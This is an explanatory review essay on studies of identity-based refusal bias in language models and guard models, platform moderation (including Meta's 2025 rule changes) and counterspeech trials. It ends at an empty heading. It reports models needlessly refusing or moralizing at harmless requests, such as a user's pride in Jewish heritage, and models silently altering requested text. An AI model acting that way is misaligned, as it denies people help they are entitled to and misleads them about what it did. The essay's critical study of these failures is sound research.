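Other experiments state an identity but don't test how a model treats an ordinary user. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 small and mid-sized open models to take on a persona, such as a Muslim or a disabled person, and then label texts. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, the models refused 14.68% of the time on average. Refusal rates ranged from 0% for one version of Qwen 2.5 to 87.36% for one version of Llama 2.

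Across the tasks, models refused most often when given a Black persona (14.67%) and next most often when given a white one (12.34%), compared with 4.24% for an able-bodied persona. This fits the results for Gemma 3, which also refused the white user often, and suggests that some models react to any mention of race. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the model and task matter more than the persona, and that earlier work probably overestimated the effect of personas. These rates are also weak evidence about how models treat users, because refusing to speak as a Black person is different from refusing to help one.

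With jokes, it is less clear that a model should ignore who is asking. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) compares requests that name both the speaker and the target of a joke with requests that name only the target. Claude refused jokes about bisexual people 20 percentage points more often when the speaker was straight. DeepSeek refused jokes about Hispanic people about 16 points more often when the speaker was white. Across the tested pairs, refusals were about 16 points less common when the speaker was blind.

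The paper criticizes both the extra suspicion and the extra latitude because the models judge the person instead of the request. That objection seems too strict. Dorn and colleagues' annotators also judged the same words very differently depending on who wrote them, and a joke about bisexual people may be affectionate from a bisexual person and hostile from someone else. But identity is only a clue to how a joke is meant. The paper's objection to the latitude given to blind speakers is stronger, since it is patronizing to treat them as harmless whatever they joke about.

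### Harmless requests about a group

A model over-refuses when it refuses a harmless prompt because of its subject. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open models did this and how often they produced harmful content in response to harmful prompts. The study collected more than seven million responses, which two of the 21 models classified.

Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61% of all harmless prompts in one collection, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latino people. When a user wrote about being proud of a Jewish heritage, the slightly older Llama 3 8B replied that it couldn't give a response that might seem discriminatory. The model treated an expression of pride as a request for hate, much as toxicity classifiers once rated "I am a gay man" as toxic.

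These prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about 13 groups. People don't usually send an assistant a bare statement, so the rates may not apply to ordinary questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 0.53% of prompts from the collection of Wikipedia sentences that Haq and Saldías also used.

The table gives results for six of the models. The middle column covers harmless requests that look like harmful ones, and the last column covers harmful requests from the same benchmark.

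| Model | Refused harmless statements about groups | Refused harmless requests that look risky | Gave harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17.1% | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.9% | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 50.0% | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, refusing more harmless requests had almost no relationship with giving fewer harmful answers (a correlation of −0.03). Airavata, a model developed for India, did badly on both, while Qwen 2.5 did well on both. Developers can therefore build a model that turns down harmful requests without many needless refusals.

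In Al Hasan and Biswas's figures, the share of harmless statements refused ranges from 2.0% to 17.1% across versions of Llama, which casts doubt on their further conclusion that refusal rates are stable within a family of models. The largest Llama model refused the fewest, but it also gave harmful answers more often than the smaller ones.

It can be hard to tell which group is at a disadvantage when assistants refuse requests about pictures. *VISTA* (2026) asked six models about photographs of people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time when the person was Asian, 36.6% when white and 35.4% when Black. Phi-3.5-Vision also refused most often for Asian people, followed by white people and then Black people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Qwen2-VL typically refused on the grounds that people shouldn't be judged by their appearance, which is often a good reason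 to refuse but should apply equally to everyone.

*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked models to transform images and found that GPT refused requests involving the word "gay" at a different rate from those involving "straight". Gemini refused far less often overall and gave more consistent results when the researchers repeated a request.

A guard model can also cut off a harmless conversation because its subject is sensitive. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions between people. People who use an assistant for emotional support may need to talk about self-harm or abuse, and a system that blocked those subjects could not help them with either.

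OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 2% of the material and ShieldGemma 1%, so neither would have interrupted many sessions. Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, and about 90% of its flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial advice. Counsellors often give advice. An operator that enforced this category would block many useful answers, and people who can't afford a doctor or lawyer would probably lose the most.

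But the main problem Kim and colleagues found was that the systems missed most of the harmful or inappropriate replies by therapists. Llama Guard caught 34% of them, OpenAI's service caught 9%, and ShieldGemma caught 3%. A low rate of flags therefore isn't evidence that a system understands sensitive conversations. The study doesn't break down the results by the client's group, so it can't show whether marginalized clients fare worse.

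### Requests for abuse

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted the names of 41 groups into each of 800 templates for requests that an assistant should refuse, such as a request for a blog post arguing that a nationality doesn't deserve education or healthcare. They sent the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

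Among religious groups, all three models refused most often to write abuse about Jews or Muslims, and least often about Taoists. Mexicans were always among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among those with the lowest. Gemini and Llama also refused more often when the target was trans people than when it was other men and women, but GPT-4o's refusal rate did not differ significantly by gender.

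Khorramrouz and Levy call this "selective refusal bias" and recommend that models judge the content and intent of a request, whichever group it names. An essay arguing that Canadians are unfit for important jobs is bigoted too, and a model has no good reason to write it. But abuse usually does more damage to a group that already faces violence or exclusion, so this gap is much less troubling than an equal gap in refusals of harmless requests. Models should close it by refusing more abuse of the groups they now protect less.

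Women were one of those less protected groups. Two of the three models were more likely to write abuse about men and women than about the other gender groups in the study, while GPT-4o showed no clear difference. Wang and Song found that some current classifiers miss hate against women more often than the same hate against other groups. The two results concern different tasks and models, but both suggest that averaging across marginalized groups can hide weak protection for women.

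The group that models protect least differs from model to model. Airavata gave harmful responses to 8.99% of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, its highest rate for any group, but Llama 3.1 8B's rate was 0.06% for that group and 0.20% for women. Al Hasan and Biswas's claim that models protect disabled people least therefore doesn't hold in general. Such small figures also depend heavily on which language model classifies the responses. Llama 3.1 8B's overall rate was 0.11% according to one of the two classifiers and 1.12% according to the other. Their classifications of refusals matched much more closely, so the over-refusal figures are more reliable.

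In both studies, models refused prompts mentioning Jewish people at high rates, whether the prompts were harmless or abusive. A model that reacted to the word "Jewish" instead of the purpose of the request would produce both results. The studies used different prompts and different sizes of Llama 3.1, so this is only a possible explanation. If it is right, this reaction protects Jewish people from abuse but also makes it harder for them to use the models to write about themselves.

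### The tone of a refusal

Refusal rates don't show what the assistant writes when it refuses. *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (Zappavigna, 2025) analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they usually begin with an apology, but then raise the moral stakes by advising users about what is "important" and "not appropriate".

That reply is reasonable when someone asks for racist jokes, but it insults the user who wrote proudly about being Jewish, or a tenant who wants help quoting her landlord's racist message in a complaint. Two assistants with the same refusal rate could therefore treat people very differently. Claude 3 Opus's mockery of less educated users was a more extreme case, because it insulted people for who they seemed to be.

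Zappavigna's study is about how assistants word refusals, not how refusal rates differ between groups. Researchers could study both together by checking whether an assistant moralizes more often when it refuses harmless requests from or about a particular group.

### From refusals to partial answers

Refusals also change over time, usually without notice. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that repeatedly asks models to reproduce 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. In 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of these requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, also described fewer explicit refusals.

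The improvement may be smaller than it looks. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited page length, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both models' refusal rates are a little over 1%. But length may not always have been the real reason. GPT-4.1 cited it when refusing a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it reproduced longer pages more than 380 times over repeated rounds.

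Some other refusals withheld descriptions of injustice. GPT-5 declined to repeat a page on ethnic stereotypes because it contained derogatory ones. Another refusal was for a page on the "Weinstein effect", the wave of sexual harassment allegations against powerful men, and came with a warning that the allegations might be defamatory. People who document abuse often have to repeat it or name those responsible, so such caution particularly affects them.

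Dai and colleagues also noticed sudden changes in refusal rates. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication. Dai and colleagues speculate that political pressure might explain such changes but say they can't establish it.

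The percentages sound more dramatic than they are because each topic had only about ten pages, and the rise for abortion came from two. Single runs can also mislead. GPT-4.1 did not refuse a page on anti-abortion movements during the regular monitoring, but when the researchers sent it the same page 100 more times, it refused 75 times.

With GPT-5, OpenAI has been moving from outright refusals to what it calls "safe completions", in which the model answers as much of a request as it safely can. In the monitoring study, GPT-5 often offered a summary or a version with some passages removed. DeepSeek sometimes replaced the text. When asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it wrote that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". Dai and colleagues left such responses out of their refusal rates unless the model openly declined, so a falling rate may partly mean that failures have become harder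 to count.

They call these strategies deceptive. That label is fair when a model appears to comply but silently changes the content, but less fair when the model offers a summary and explains why. Their test is also unusually strict, since an ordinary user who asks about abortion may be happy with a good summary.

It matters a lot whether the assistant explains what it changed. Suppose it writes the tenant's complaint but replaces her landlord's exact words with "offensive remarks". If it tells her, she can put the words back. Otherwise, like the author of a secretly demoted post, she may not know her message was weakened. She may then send the complaint as it is, and the official who reads it won't learn what the landlord wrote.

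### How far do the results carry over to current assistants?

Many of these experiments used small open models, partly because anyone can repeat the experiment on the same model. Testing commercial assistants costs more. Dai and colleagues paid between $150 and $210 for each round with GPT-5, and repeating every request 100 times would have cost at least $15,000 a round.

Small models are a poor guide to the size of the problem in larger ones. Llama 3.3 70B refused less than a quarter as many harmless statements about groups as Llama 3.1 8B. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that false refusals nearly disappeared in newer Llama and Qwen models but increased in Gemma. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model refused 0.19% of the offensiveness ratings, while a 9-billion-parameter model from the next generation, Gemma 2, refused 13.18%. Size doesn't guarantee equal treatment, either. Claude 3 Opus,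 Anthropic's largest model in 2024, had the gap that the much smaller Llama 3 lacked.

None of these experiments measured how often the leading assistants of late 2026 refuse different groups of users. A low overall rate of needless refusals would limit the possible gap between groups but wouldn't rule one out. If an assistant refuses 0.5% of all harmless requests, and one group sends 5% of all harmless requests, the assistant could be refusing up to 10% of that group's harmless requests. It is unlikely that every needless refusal would fall on one group, but finding the actual gap would require separate refusal rates for each group.

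A good test would use harmless requests that people make, such as letters to landlords or questions about benefits, and repeat each one many times. It would supply the user's identity in the ways an assistant normally learns it, including through stored memories, and have speakers of a dialect write the requests in that dialect. It would also record needless questions, lectures and undisclosed omissions, because an assistant can fail a user in these ways without refusing outright.

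## What users report, and whether moderation lets targeted people speak

Tests and audits measure how often a system makes mistakes, but not whether people post less because of those mistakes or because of abuse the system left up. Researchers have to ask users or watch what they do to find that out.

### Who loses posts and accounts

*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 909 adults in the United States about whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with". Of all respondents, 29% reported losing content and 12% reported losing an account.

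Trans people were the most likely to report losing content. Among trans participants, 46% had lost content and 19% an account, compared with 26% and 10% of cisgender participants. Among conservatives, 34% had lost content and 21% an account, compared with 25% and 10% of political moderates. Black participants were more likely than white participants to have lost an account (16% against 10%), but the difference in lost content could be due to chance. Gay, lesbian and bisexual people who weren't trans weren't clearly more likely to report removals, and neither were people of colour who weren't Black.

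The researchers recruited extra members of several groups through an online panel, so the overall figures aren't estimates for the whole country. They adjusted for age, income and education, among other things, but not for how much people post. People who post more have more posts to lose, which could explain part of any of these gaps.

Haimson and colleagues also analysed detailed answers from 207 conservative, trans or Black users who had experienced a removal. Some belonged to more than one group. The table shows the share of each group that described losing each kind of content.

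| Removed content | Conservative (70) | Trans (66) | Black (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly false information | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| Posts about Covid-19 | 19% | 6% | 2% |
| Adult content that broke the site's rules | 14% | 5% | 11% |
| Content removed as "adult" that followed the rules | 3% | 21% | 8% |
| Criticism or insults aimed at a dominant group | 1% | 15% | 7% |
| Posts about racism or racial justice | 1% | 6% | 11% |

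Tumblr took down a photo of one trans participant with their chest taped flat, although the site allowed such photos. Facebook removed another's link to an educational blog about genital surgery, even though its rules permit nudity in that context. A third had a post about being gay removed as "adult content".

Haimson and colleagues conclude that the content conservatives had removed was mostly harmful and against the rules, while trans and Black participants often had posts about their identities removed that followed the rules or fell into a grey area. Their table supports this better for trans participants than for Black participants. Eleven Black participants reported removals of posts about racism, but eleven also reported removals of adult content that broke the rules.

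These numbers are small, and the researchers had to judge from people's descriptions whether a post had broken a rule. They disclose that they are all politically liberal, which could have affected how they judged the harder cases. In one of the easy cases, Facebook banned a conservative man for 30 days after he wrote that he hated LGBT people. He told the researchers that his post wasn't hate speech, "it was just truth".

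### What users can't see

His answer shows why a removal isn't necessarily a mistake just because the person who posted the content disagrees with it. The survey also can't show whether a machine removed the content. Of the participants who had lost content, 68% thought the platform had removed it, about 23% thought another user acting as a moderator had, and about 14% were unsure. "The platform" could mean a classifier, an employee, or an employee who acted on another user's complaint. *(In)visible moderation* (Thach, Mayworm and colleagues, 2022), a study of marginalized users on Twitch and Reddit, also notes that users can rarely see the process behind a removal, which makes bias hard to assess.

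Surveys may miss some removals as well. A user who doesn't know that a platform has demoted her posts can't report it.

Collecting removed posts improves on people's descriptions of them because others can read each post and judge whether it broke a rule. *Who Should Set the Standards?*, published in 2025, collected Arabic posts about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. In May 2021, its researchers invited Arab users to submit the text of posts that Facebook had removed, with the dates, and received 588 responses within two weeks. But the volunteers chose what to submit, and the form spread on Facebook during a campaign to give its app bad ratings. The collection can therefore show what some removed posts said, but not how often Facebook wrongly removed Arabic posts.

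A platform's own records would be even better evidence. According to press reports that Haimson and colleagues cite, Facebook's researchers found in 2019 that a proposed automated moderation system for Instagram was 50% more likely to disable a Black user's account than a white user's. Managers stopped the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias. Unlike the survey answers, this finding is definitely about automated decisions, but it doesn't show how many of them were wrong.

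### Coded spelling and dropped subjects

Many users change how they write to avoid removals. Some put asterisks inside sensitive words, as El Touny described. Haimson and colleagues cite reports that Black activists use slang, emojis and hashtags to get posts about racism past Facebook's moderators. The activists also keep back-up accounts and have a system for telling each other who has been suspended and for which posts.

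Someone who writes "r*cism" to get a post past moderation has still said everything she wanted to say, and her readers can understand it. This resembles testimonial smothering, but she hasn't cut her testimony short. Writing in code takes extra effort, though, and people who search for the ordinary word may not find the post. If a code becomes too obscure, newcomers won't understand it, and the writer loses part of her audience.

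Dropping a subject altogether is closer to smothering. Facebook removed the activist Carolyn Wysinger's critical reply to a racist post as hate speech and warned her of a harsher ban if she posted it again. Suppose a user in her position then stops writing about racism. The user's followers may have understood the reply, so the ignorance behind the silence is the company's. The silence is smothering in Dotson's sense only if the company counts as part of the user's audience. It arguably does, because the user can't reach those followers without first considering how the company will react.

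People who go quiet because of abuse often fit the concept less well. A man who threatens a woman for her opinions may understand them completely and want her to stop. If she is too frightened to speak, Langton would say that she has not performed even a locutionary act.

A better example of smothering comes from Bangladesh. *Mod-Guide* (Das, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which religious minorities went quiet online because they feared isolation, or adjusted what they said to suit the Muslim majority. Many in the majority misinterpret minority practices, such as the use of idols in Hindu worship. Minorities hold back partly because of the ignorance of the audience they would be speaking to.

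### Does protection bring people back?

Defenders of moderation argue that removing abuse lets more people speak. In *When Law Frees Us to Speak*, the legal scholars Citron and Penney (2019) make a similar argument for laws against online harassment. They describe how the comedian Leslie Jones shut down her Twitter account in 2016 after users sent her racist and sexist abuse. Hackers also replaced her website with images of her passport and licence, fake nude photographs and a video of a dead gorilla.

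Abuse clearly drove Jones off Twitter, at least for a time, but one case doesn't show how often this happens. Citron and Penney write that Penney has empirically proved the chilling effect of online abuse, but the studies they cite for this concern surveillance and regulation.

They also report a March 2015 survey of about 1,200 American internet users, recruited through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. Participants imagined that the government had passed a law with tough penalties for posting content meant to harass or intimidate someone, and said whether the law would make them more or less likely to do various things online.

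Citron and Penney conclude that such a law would encourage speech more than chill it, but the numbers don't clearly support this. 62% of participants said the law would either have no impact on their speaking or writing about certain topics or make them more likely to do it, and 56% said the same about contributing to social networks. Apparently, the other 38% and 44% would do these things less, which is a considerable chilling effect. Combining "no impact" with "more likely" also hides how many people the law would encourage.

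Women gave more favourable answers than men about spending time online, sharing their own content and contributing to social networks. Citron and Penney take this to mean that the law would lead women to speak more. But women's average could also be higher because the law would discourage fewer women than men. The differences were small, at most 0.15 on the answer scale, and there was no clear difference on the question about speaking or writing, which is the most relevant of the four to silencing.

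Citron and Penney's real example is Holly Jacobs, who dropped her pseudonym in 2012 to talk to the press about sexual images of her that someone had posted without her consent. She then founded an organization that campaigned for laws against such images. Only three states had such a law when the organization's future president wrote the first model law, and forty-one had one by 2019. Jacobs's decision to speak out helped bring about these laws, so they can't be what led her to speak under her own name again.

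Randomized trials give much better evidence than a question about an imaginary law. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two, with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. The first filtered comments that users had reported. The second, which ran in 2023 and 2024, used a classifier to score posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and filtered offensive ones from the newsfeed. Filtering made offensive content less visible, but users didn't join more conversations, visit more often or write offensive content less often.

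The trials are strong evidence against the broad claim that a cleaner feed makes people in general speak up. Instagram's founder suggested something like this when he presented automatic comment filtering as a response to toxic comments that discourage people from expressing themselves. The trials are weaker evidence about people in Jones's position. Most Nextdoor users presumably never face a campaign of abuse, and an average over 200,000 people could hide a large effect on the few who do. Hiding a rude comment about parking is also very different from stopping a stranger who sends death threats.

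### What happened when Meta loosened its rules

Meta provided another test, on a far larger scale, in January 2025, when it made its filters less aggressive and changed what counts as hateful. Fortune (2025) reported that the new rules allow users to call gay people mentally ill. Meta also deleted the statement that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion" from its explanation of the policy.

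If that sentence was right, people in the targeted groups should have posted less after the change, and if critics of over-removal were right, they should also have had fewer harmless posts removed. Meta could check both predictions, but its reports don't break down posting or moderation mistakes by group.

Meta's reports do show fewer mistakes overall. *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong. Meta then turned off some error-prone automated systems and added review before some removals. That spring, it reported that mistakes had halved, a figure that covered only the United States. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) later put the U.S. reduction at more than 75%.

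SMEX, a digital-rights organization in Lebanon, replied that Meta was making fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations. A platform that takes down 100 posts, 10 of them wrongly, can halve its mistakes by taking down only 50, even if it is still wrong 10% of the time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave a worldwide figure of about one wrong removal in ten. That is at the better end of the December 2024 estimate, so removals may have become only a little more accurate, although the United States could have done better than the worldwide figure. The fall in mistakes still helps users whose harmless posts stay up, whether the filter has become more accurate or just less active.

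Meta's figures on abuse are harder to interpret. They measure prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to rule-breaking posts. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Meanwhile, the company's proactive detection of hateful conduct fell by 7% and its automated detection of bullying by 12%, according to Social Media Today. Prevalence of bullying rose again later in the year, but Meta attributed most of the increase to changes in how it trains reviewers and labels its samples.

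A Meta spokesman has since said that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025. The campaign group UltraViolet (2025) had already objected that Meta's figures probably understate the harm because the company had narrowed its definition of harmful content. This seriously weakens any comparison of the figures from before and after the change. A post calling gay people mentally ill counted as a violation in December 2024 but not in February 2025, so gay users could see more such posts while the official prevalence of hateful conduct stayed flat.

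The measurement is also changing again. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that Meta would use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next report. If similar models find violations and estimate how many remain, they could miss the same ones both times. The next report, covering the first half of 2026, showed less nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, which Meta credited to language models that close gaps in enforcement. Trans users' main complaint in the 2021 survey was that sites mistook their posts for adult content, and Meta didn't report how many such posts the new models removed.

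### Counts and surveys by outside groups

Other organizations have counted abuse without relying on Meta's definitions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter moderation, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at members of Congress. After Meta reduced moderation, hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reported that racist and gendered abuse both increased.

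These increases are large, but Meta's rule change may not be the only cause. Raw counts also rise when people comment more, and Donald Trump returned to the presidency in the same month. The study also tracked what politicians received, not what they or anyone else stopped saying. Members of Congress have staff to run their pages and strong reasons to stay online, so they are a poor guide to how ordinary users would respond.

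The Jewish civil-rights group ADL ran a similar study of 337,763 comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress, using Perspective and its own antisemitism classifier. It blamed Meta for a rise in antisemitic comments. According to JNS, Meta replied that its old rules would also have allowed all but one of the report's examples. If so, the rule change doesn't explain why those comments were up, but the old rules hadn't protected the people targeted either.

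The most direct attempt to ask affected users is a survey by three advocacy groups, UltraViolet, All Out and GLAAD. *More Hate, Fewer Protections* (Sherman, Toledo and Garfield, 2025) reports answers from 7,032 active users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 86 countries. Of these, 72% thought harmful content aimed at protected groups had increased since January 2025, and more than a quarter said they had been targets. Asked how safe they felt expressing themselves, 51% answered "much less safe" and another 26% "a bit less safe".

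The groups recruited respondents through their own mailing lists and social media pages. They avoided advertising the survey more widely because they feared trolls would fill it in, and they state that the results don't generalize to all Meta users. People who follow these groups had probably heard about the new rules, which could have made them more worried and more likely to notice abuse. On the other hand, the survey covered only active users, so it missed anyone who had already left because of abuse. There was also no survey from before the change to compare with.

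GLAAD lists increased self-censorship among the survey's findings, and one respondent wrote of being scared to comment against the president. But the published questions were about how safe people feel, not whether they post less, and someone can feel less safe and keep posting. The survey is good evidence that many respondents felt less safe, but only indirect evidence that they censored themselves.

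### Myanmar and Tigray

The worst known failures of moderation happened in languages that platforms served badly. Sabadin and colleagues describe two, in Myanmar and Ethiopia. For many people in Myanmar, Facebook was in effect the whole internet. A human-rights assessment that Facebook commissioned from the consultancy BSR concluded in 2018 that the company had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence there. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that during the war in northern Ethiopia, Meta's algorithms had amplified posts against Tigrayans and its systems had failed to deal with them properly.

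Neither report, as Sabadin and colleagues describe it, measured whether members of the targeted groups posted less. It would be strange to demand that, because incitement can get people killed, which is a worse harm than silencing. These cases give the strongest reason to moderate, and that reason doesn't depend on any theory of silencing. Amnesty also complained that Meta amplified the posts, so leaving them up was only part of the problem. Meta could have stopped promoting the posts without deleting any of them.

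In languages with little training data, making a filter more sensitive to correct such failures would also remove more of the speakers' ordinary posts, as Sabadin and colleagues warn. AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, notes documented cases in the Global South of both absent moderation and censorship by keyword. Safer moderation there depends on data and reviewers from the communities concerned, not just on a different threshold.

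### When one person suffers both harms

DSA Observatory (2023) counts a platform's refusal to remove abuse as unequal moderation, alongside unjustified removals and demotions. Both problems can affect the same user, even in a single conversation. *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design* (2025), a paper on moderation tools, cites a study of blind TikTok users, one of whom reported being flagged for bullying after replying to someone who had harassed them about their disability. In the survey by Sherman and colleagues, a respondent said they had repeatedly reported a meme of dangling feet in trans flag socks, with the pronouns "was/were", and that Facebook replied each time that it didn't break the rules.

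How a moderation change affects a group's speech depends on what each error leads people to do, which Meta's reports don't cover. Suppose that a looser filter spares trans users 100 wrongful removals a year and lets through 20 more threats against them. Subtracting one from the other gives a gain of 80. But if one of those threats drives out a woman who posts 200 times a year, the group loses more posts than it got back, and she loses her place in the conversation. If the filter instead spares people who were about to lose their accounts for good, the gain could be larger than 80.

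Meta could have stopped removing surgery photos, which Facebook's rules already permitted, without also letting users call gay people mentally ill. EFF had criticized the company for years for removing LGBTQ+ speech, and at first welcomed its promise to make fewer mistakes. It then objected that Meta had allowed dehumanizing statements instead of fixing the areas it had long over-moderated.

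## Whether answering hateful speech works better than removing it

Platforms can also leave hateful or false posts up and rely on people to answer them. This approach, called counterspeech, is attractive because filters make so many mistakes. When a filter takes a friendly greeting for hate, the greeting disappears, but if a stranger makes the same mistake and replies "please don't use that word", the greeting stays up and the friends can explain. A reply can also show other readers what is wrong with a hateful post, which deleting it doesn't do.

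This argument assumes that someone is willing to answer and that others will listen.

### Who is in a position to answer?

Langton raised the main objection in her 1993 paper, arguing that if hearers don't recognize what women do with their words, women are badly placed to fight speech with more speech. Whether they can do so, she wrote, "depends on whether, and to what extent, women can speak". Ronzoni (2024), in *Pornography as Illocutionary Harm*, recalls Langton's example of Linda Marchiano, who wrote a memoir, *Ordeal*, to denounce her treatment in the pornography industry. Sellers advertised it as an "erotic autobiography".

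Even people whom others take seriously may not want to answer hateful speech, since they would have to argue with someone who has just insulted them. For *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) set up accounts to reply to xenophobic tweets and got 418 responses from the people who had posted them. Only 13 were apologetic, while 180 repeated the xenophobic message or attacked the account. The accounts had invented owners, but an immigrant who sent the same replies would have received those attacks personally.

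### Blocking what a sentence takes for granted

Langton's later paper "Blocking as Counter-Speech" (2018) proposes a way to answer hateful speech that needs little argument. It deals with presuppositions, which a speaker takes for granted without asserting. Suppose a man writes in a neighbourhood group, "Even the Roma family keeps its garden tidy." He asserts that the garden is tidy, but by writing "even" he presupposes that nobody would expect this of a Roma family. If no reader questions this, the conversation continues as though they all agreed.

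A neighbour who replies that the garden is a mess disputes the man's claim but not the prejudice behind it. She could block that presupposition by asking, "What do you mean, 'even'?" The man would then have to defend the prejudice openly or back away from it.

Langton thinks blocking can do more than register disagreement. A presupposition becomes part of the conversation only if hearers go along with it, so a hearer can keep it out by objecting. Valek generalizes this strategy in *Silencing as Resistance* (2023). If hearers can silence a speaker by withholding something her speech act needs, they can use the same means against discriminatory speech.

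Blocking is quick, but it doesn't work on everything. An open threat, for example, contains no hidden assumption that a question could expose. Blocking also depends on other readers accepting the question as a fair challenge. If a Roma neighbour asks it, they may decide that she is too sensitive, which repeats the problem Langton originally described. A neighbour who isn't Roma may find it easier to block the remark, and has less to fear from the response.

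### Who should speak, and when

In a 2017 defence of counterspeech, the philosopher Maxime Lepoutre argued that the state should answer hate speech too, so that the burden doesn't fall only on the targets. He reasoned that the state can speak with an authority that most individuals lack. This helps less where the government is hostile to the targeted group.

Lepoutre's "Can 'More Speech' Counter Ignorant Speech?" (2019) responds to McGowan's argument that a harmful assumption is easier to introduce into a conversation than to remove. A reply always comes after the false claim and has to repeat it to deny it, which can make the claim more memorable. Lepoutre recommends affirming something true instead of only denying what is false, and doing so before the falsehood spreads. For example, a school could teach the history of Roma people in a town before anyone posts falsehoods about them.

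### Does silencing justify removal?

Even if some speech silences people who can't easily answer it, it may not follow that someone should remove it. Ronzoni accepts Langton's account of how pornography could silence women but denies that the account weakens the case against censorship.

In Ronzoni's view, the harm comes from the authority that some audiences give to pornographers, not from the words or pictures. She compares pornographers to a legislator under apartheid who declares that Black people may not vote. The remedy is to take away his power to disenfranchise people, so that repeating the declaration no longer costs Black citizens the vote. Pornographers' authority is informal, so a legislature can't repeal it, but better sex education and public money for other kinds of erotica could weaken it. She would also allow much stricter regulation, such as requiring teenagers to have sex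 education before they can watch pornography.

Ronzoni answers the silencing objection by pointing out that silencing is usually partial. Women whose refusals often go unrecognized can still make some people understand them, and men can help them. Censorship also wouldn't immediately undo what audiences have already learned. She would accept a ban only as a last resort, with strong evidence that it would work and milder measures would not.

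This is a good argument about speech that harms people because an audience defers to the speaker, as when an influencer's followers believe his claim that trans people are mentally ill. It doesn't fit the abuse that drove Leslie Jones off Twitter, since strangers can frighten someone into leaving even if nobody sees them as authorities. Ronzoni is also discussing bans on publication and distribution, whereas people can usually publish a post elsewhere after a platform removes it. Some of her proposals, such as disclaimers and restricted access, are closer to labelling or demoting a post than to answering it.

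### Trials of replies written by people

In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic or racist tweets to a control group or to one of three kinds of reply. The first appealed to empathy, for instance by saying that such language hurts African Americans. The second warned that friends and family could see the tweet. The third was a humorous picture of an animal with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting".

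Users in the empathy group were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet and posted an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks. Neither result was statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes, though the first came very close. A joint test showed that empathy had some effect. Humour and warnings had no consistent effect.

Users in the empathy group also posted about 92 fewer tweets of all kinds, though this result was no more certain. If the reply caused that drop, it mostly discouraged tweeting in general, since only about one in seventy of the missing tweets was xenophobic. Hangartner and colleagues recommend that future studies check whether counterspeech has such chilling effects.

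The trial by Gennaro and colleagues was larger, with replies to 2,102 xenophobic tweets. Three types of reply asked the sender to see things from a minority's perspective, for example by recalling a time when someone had attacked them online. These replies raised the share of senders who deleted the tweet from 5.1% to 8.7%. When the reply only expressed disapproval, the share was 6.6%, and the difference from 5.1% could be due to chance. The perspective replies had no clear effect on what senders posted over the following four weeks.

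The tweets that received those replies also got fewer likes (0.9 on average, compared with 2.0 in the control group), although this result was weaker after correction. If the result holds up, answering a hateful post may do more to discourage other people from endorsing it than to persuade its author.

### Trials of replies written by language models

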